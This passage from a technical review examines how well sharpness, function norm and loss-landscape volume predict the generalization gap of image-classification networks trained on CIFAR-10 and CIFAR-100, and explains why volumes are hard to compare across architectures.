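The study covered 12 settings, each with one dataset, architecture and optimizer. Eight used ResNet-18 or VGG13 on CIFAR-10, and four used a WideResNet or a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Half the settings left out the usual normalization layers. In each setting, the researchers trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and other choices, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 networks per setting.

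One test fits the generalization gap as a weighted sum of sharpness and complexity and measures the fit by R², the share of the variation in the gap that the sum accounts for. The other takes only pairs of networks in which one is lower on both measures, and counts how often that one still has the larger gap.

The most consistent combination of two measures was the average rise in training loss under large noise and the "function norm", the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs. In 11 of the 12 settings, this combination had an R² between 0.70 and 0.97 and was wrong on 1.5% to 12.8% of the pairs for which it made a prediction. The exception was a WideResNet without normalization, where R² was 0.32 and the error rate was 31.3%. No other combination of two measures did well there either.

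The amount of noise used to measure sharpness made a large difference. When Cheng and colleagues used sharpness alone, measured by the trace of the Hessian at the solution and adjusted for the size of each weight, it ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly in six of the eight settings they highlight. For the vision transformer with normalization, it ordered 84.8% of pairs wrongly (a tau of −0.70). Measuring sharpness with added noise half the size of each weight lowered that share to 26.6%. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the same change lowered it from 55.4% to 13.3%.

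This result supports the idea that the wider surroundings of a solution contain information about the gap that is absent from the curvature at a single point. Volume at a realistic loss threshold also depends on those surroundings, while the Laplace log-determinant relies on the curvature at the solution. Cheng and colleagues did not test the log-determinant, so its tau of 0.82 on very small networks may not hold for large ones.

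When networks from different settings were pooled, the function norm and the ordinary size of the weights differed greatly. The table shows each measure combined with the average rise in loss under large noise.

| Networks pooled | Function norm: R² / wrong pairs | Weight norm: R² / wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Four architectures, CIFAR-10, SGD (152 networks) | 0.88 / 2.1% | 0.17 / 29.9% |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW (309) | 0.32 / 6.6% | 0.14 / 27.0% |
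| Three architectures, two datasets (88) | 0.92 / 3.0% | 0.89 / 9.2% |
| Six architectures, two datasets (223) | 0.87 / 2.7% | 0.04 / 30.7% |

The low error rates partly reflect the choice of pairs. If two measures are each wrong on 25% of pairs, independently of each other, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are wrong on only 10% of those. The test leaves out the remaining 37.5%, where predictions have not improved. R² doesn't have this problem, and it rose when Cheng and colleagues used both measures. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, R² was 0.86 for sharpness, 0.20 for the function norm and 0.95 for the two together.

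The function norm also has a weakness, because the study measures the gap in loss, not in error. Suppose a network with two classes mislabels 5% of test images and scores the wrong class 2 points higher each time. Each mistake has a loss of about 2.1. Doubling all the output scores raises this to about 4.0 without changing any predicted labels. The function norm doubles and the gap in loss nearly doubles, while the gap in error stays the same. Some of the function norm's success may therefore come from predicting how confident the networks are when they are wrong. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would show whether it does.

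### Why log volumes are hard to compare between architectures

None of these studies samples the volume for networks with different architectures and compares it with their generalization gaps. Pittorino and colleagues calculated local entropy for one shallow architecture, Shoham and colleagues inferred volume from curvature, and Zhang and Louis used a Gaussian process. Sampling would avoid those approximations, but the volumes would be hard to interpret when the networks have different numbers of weights.

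Volumes are hard to compare between networks with different numbers of weights because their order can depend on the choice of units. Suppose two regions have ordinary geometric volumes of 10^−500 in a network with 1,000 weights and 10^−800 in a network with 2,000 weights. The first is larger in these units. If we measure every weight in units a tenth as large, each width becomes ten times as large, and the volumes become 10^500 and 10^1,200. The second is now larger, although the networks haven't changed. If both networks had the same number of weights, the change of units would multiply both volumes by the same factor and preserve their order.

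Measuring volume under a prior removes the units but requires a similar choice, the prior's width. The width determines how much each constrained weight reduces the volume, so it matters more for larger networks with more constrained weights. Standard initialization distributions also depend on the number of neurons in each layer, so two architectures usually have different priors.

Dividing the log volume by the number of weights doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the data confine each of 1,000 weights to a tenth of its prior range. The volume is 10^−1,000, so its base-10 log averages −1 per weight. Adding 9,000 weights that have no effect leaves the volume unchanged but moves the average to −0.1, which makes the network look much flatter even though it computes the same functions. If the data instead confine the added weights as tightly as the original ones, the average stays at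 −1 while the total log volume falls to −10,000. The total is sensibly unchanged in the first case, but the average doesn't reflect the added constraints in the second, so the right comparison depends on what the extra weights do.

A local volume also leaves out the copies of a network made by reordering its neurons. There are about 10^158 of these for a hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10^375 for one of 200. P(S) includes them, so it is better suited to comparing architectures.

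Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments come closest to a direct test, because they estimated P(S) by sampling networks of different widths and depths. On their very small training sets, P(S) did not predict the benefit of width for SGD and was at best a rough guide to the effect of depth. For larger datasets, a practical design would rank networks by local volume within each architecture, with the training set and prior held fixed, and then average the values of tau. That would show whether volume predicts the effects of training choices, but not whether it can help anyone choose an architecture.
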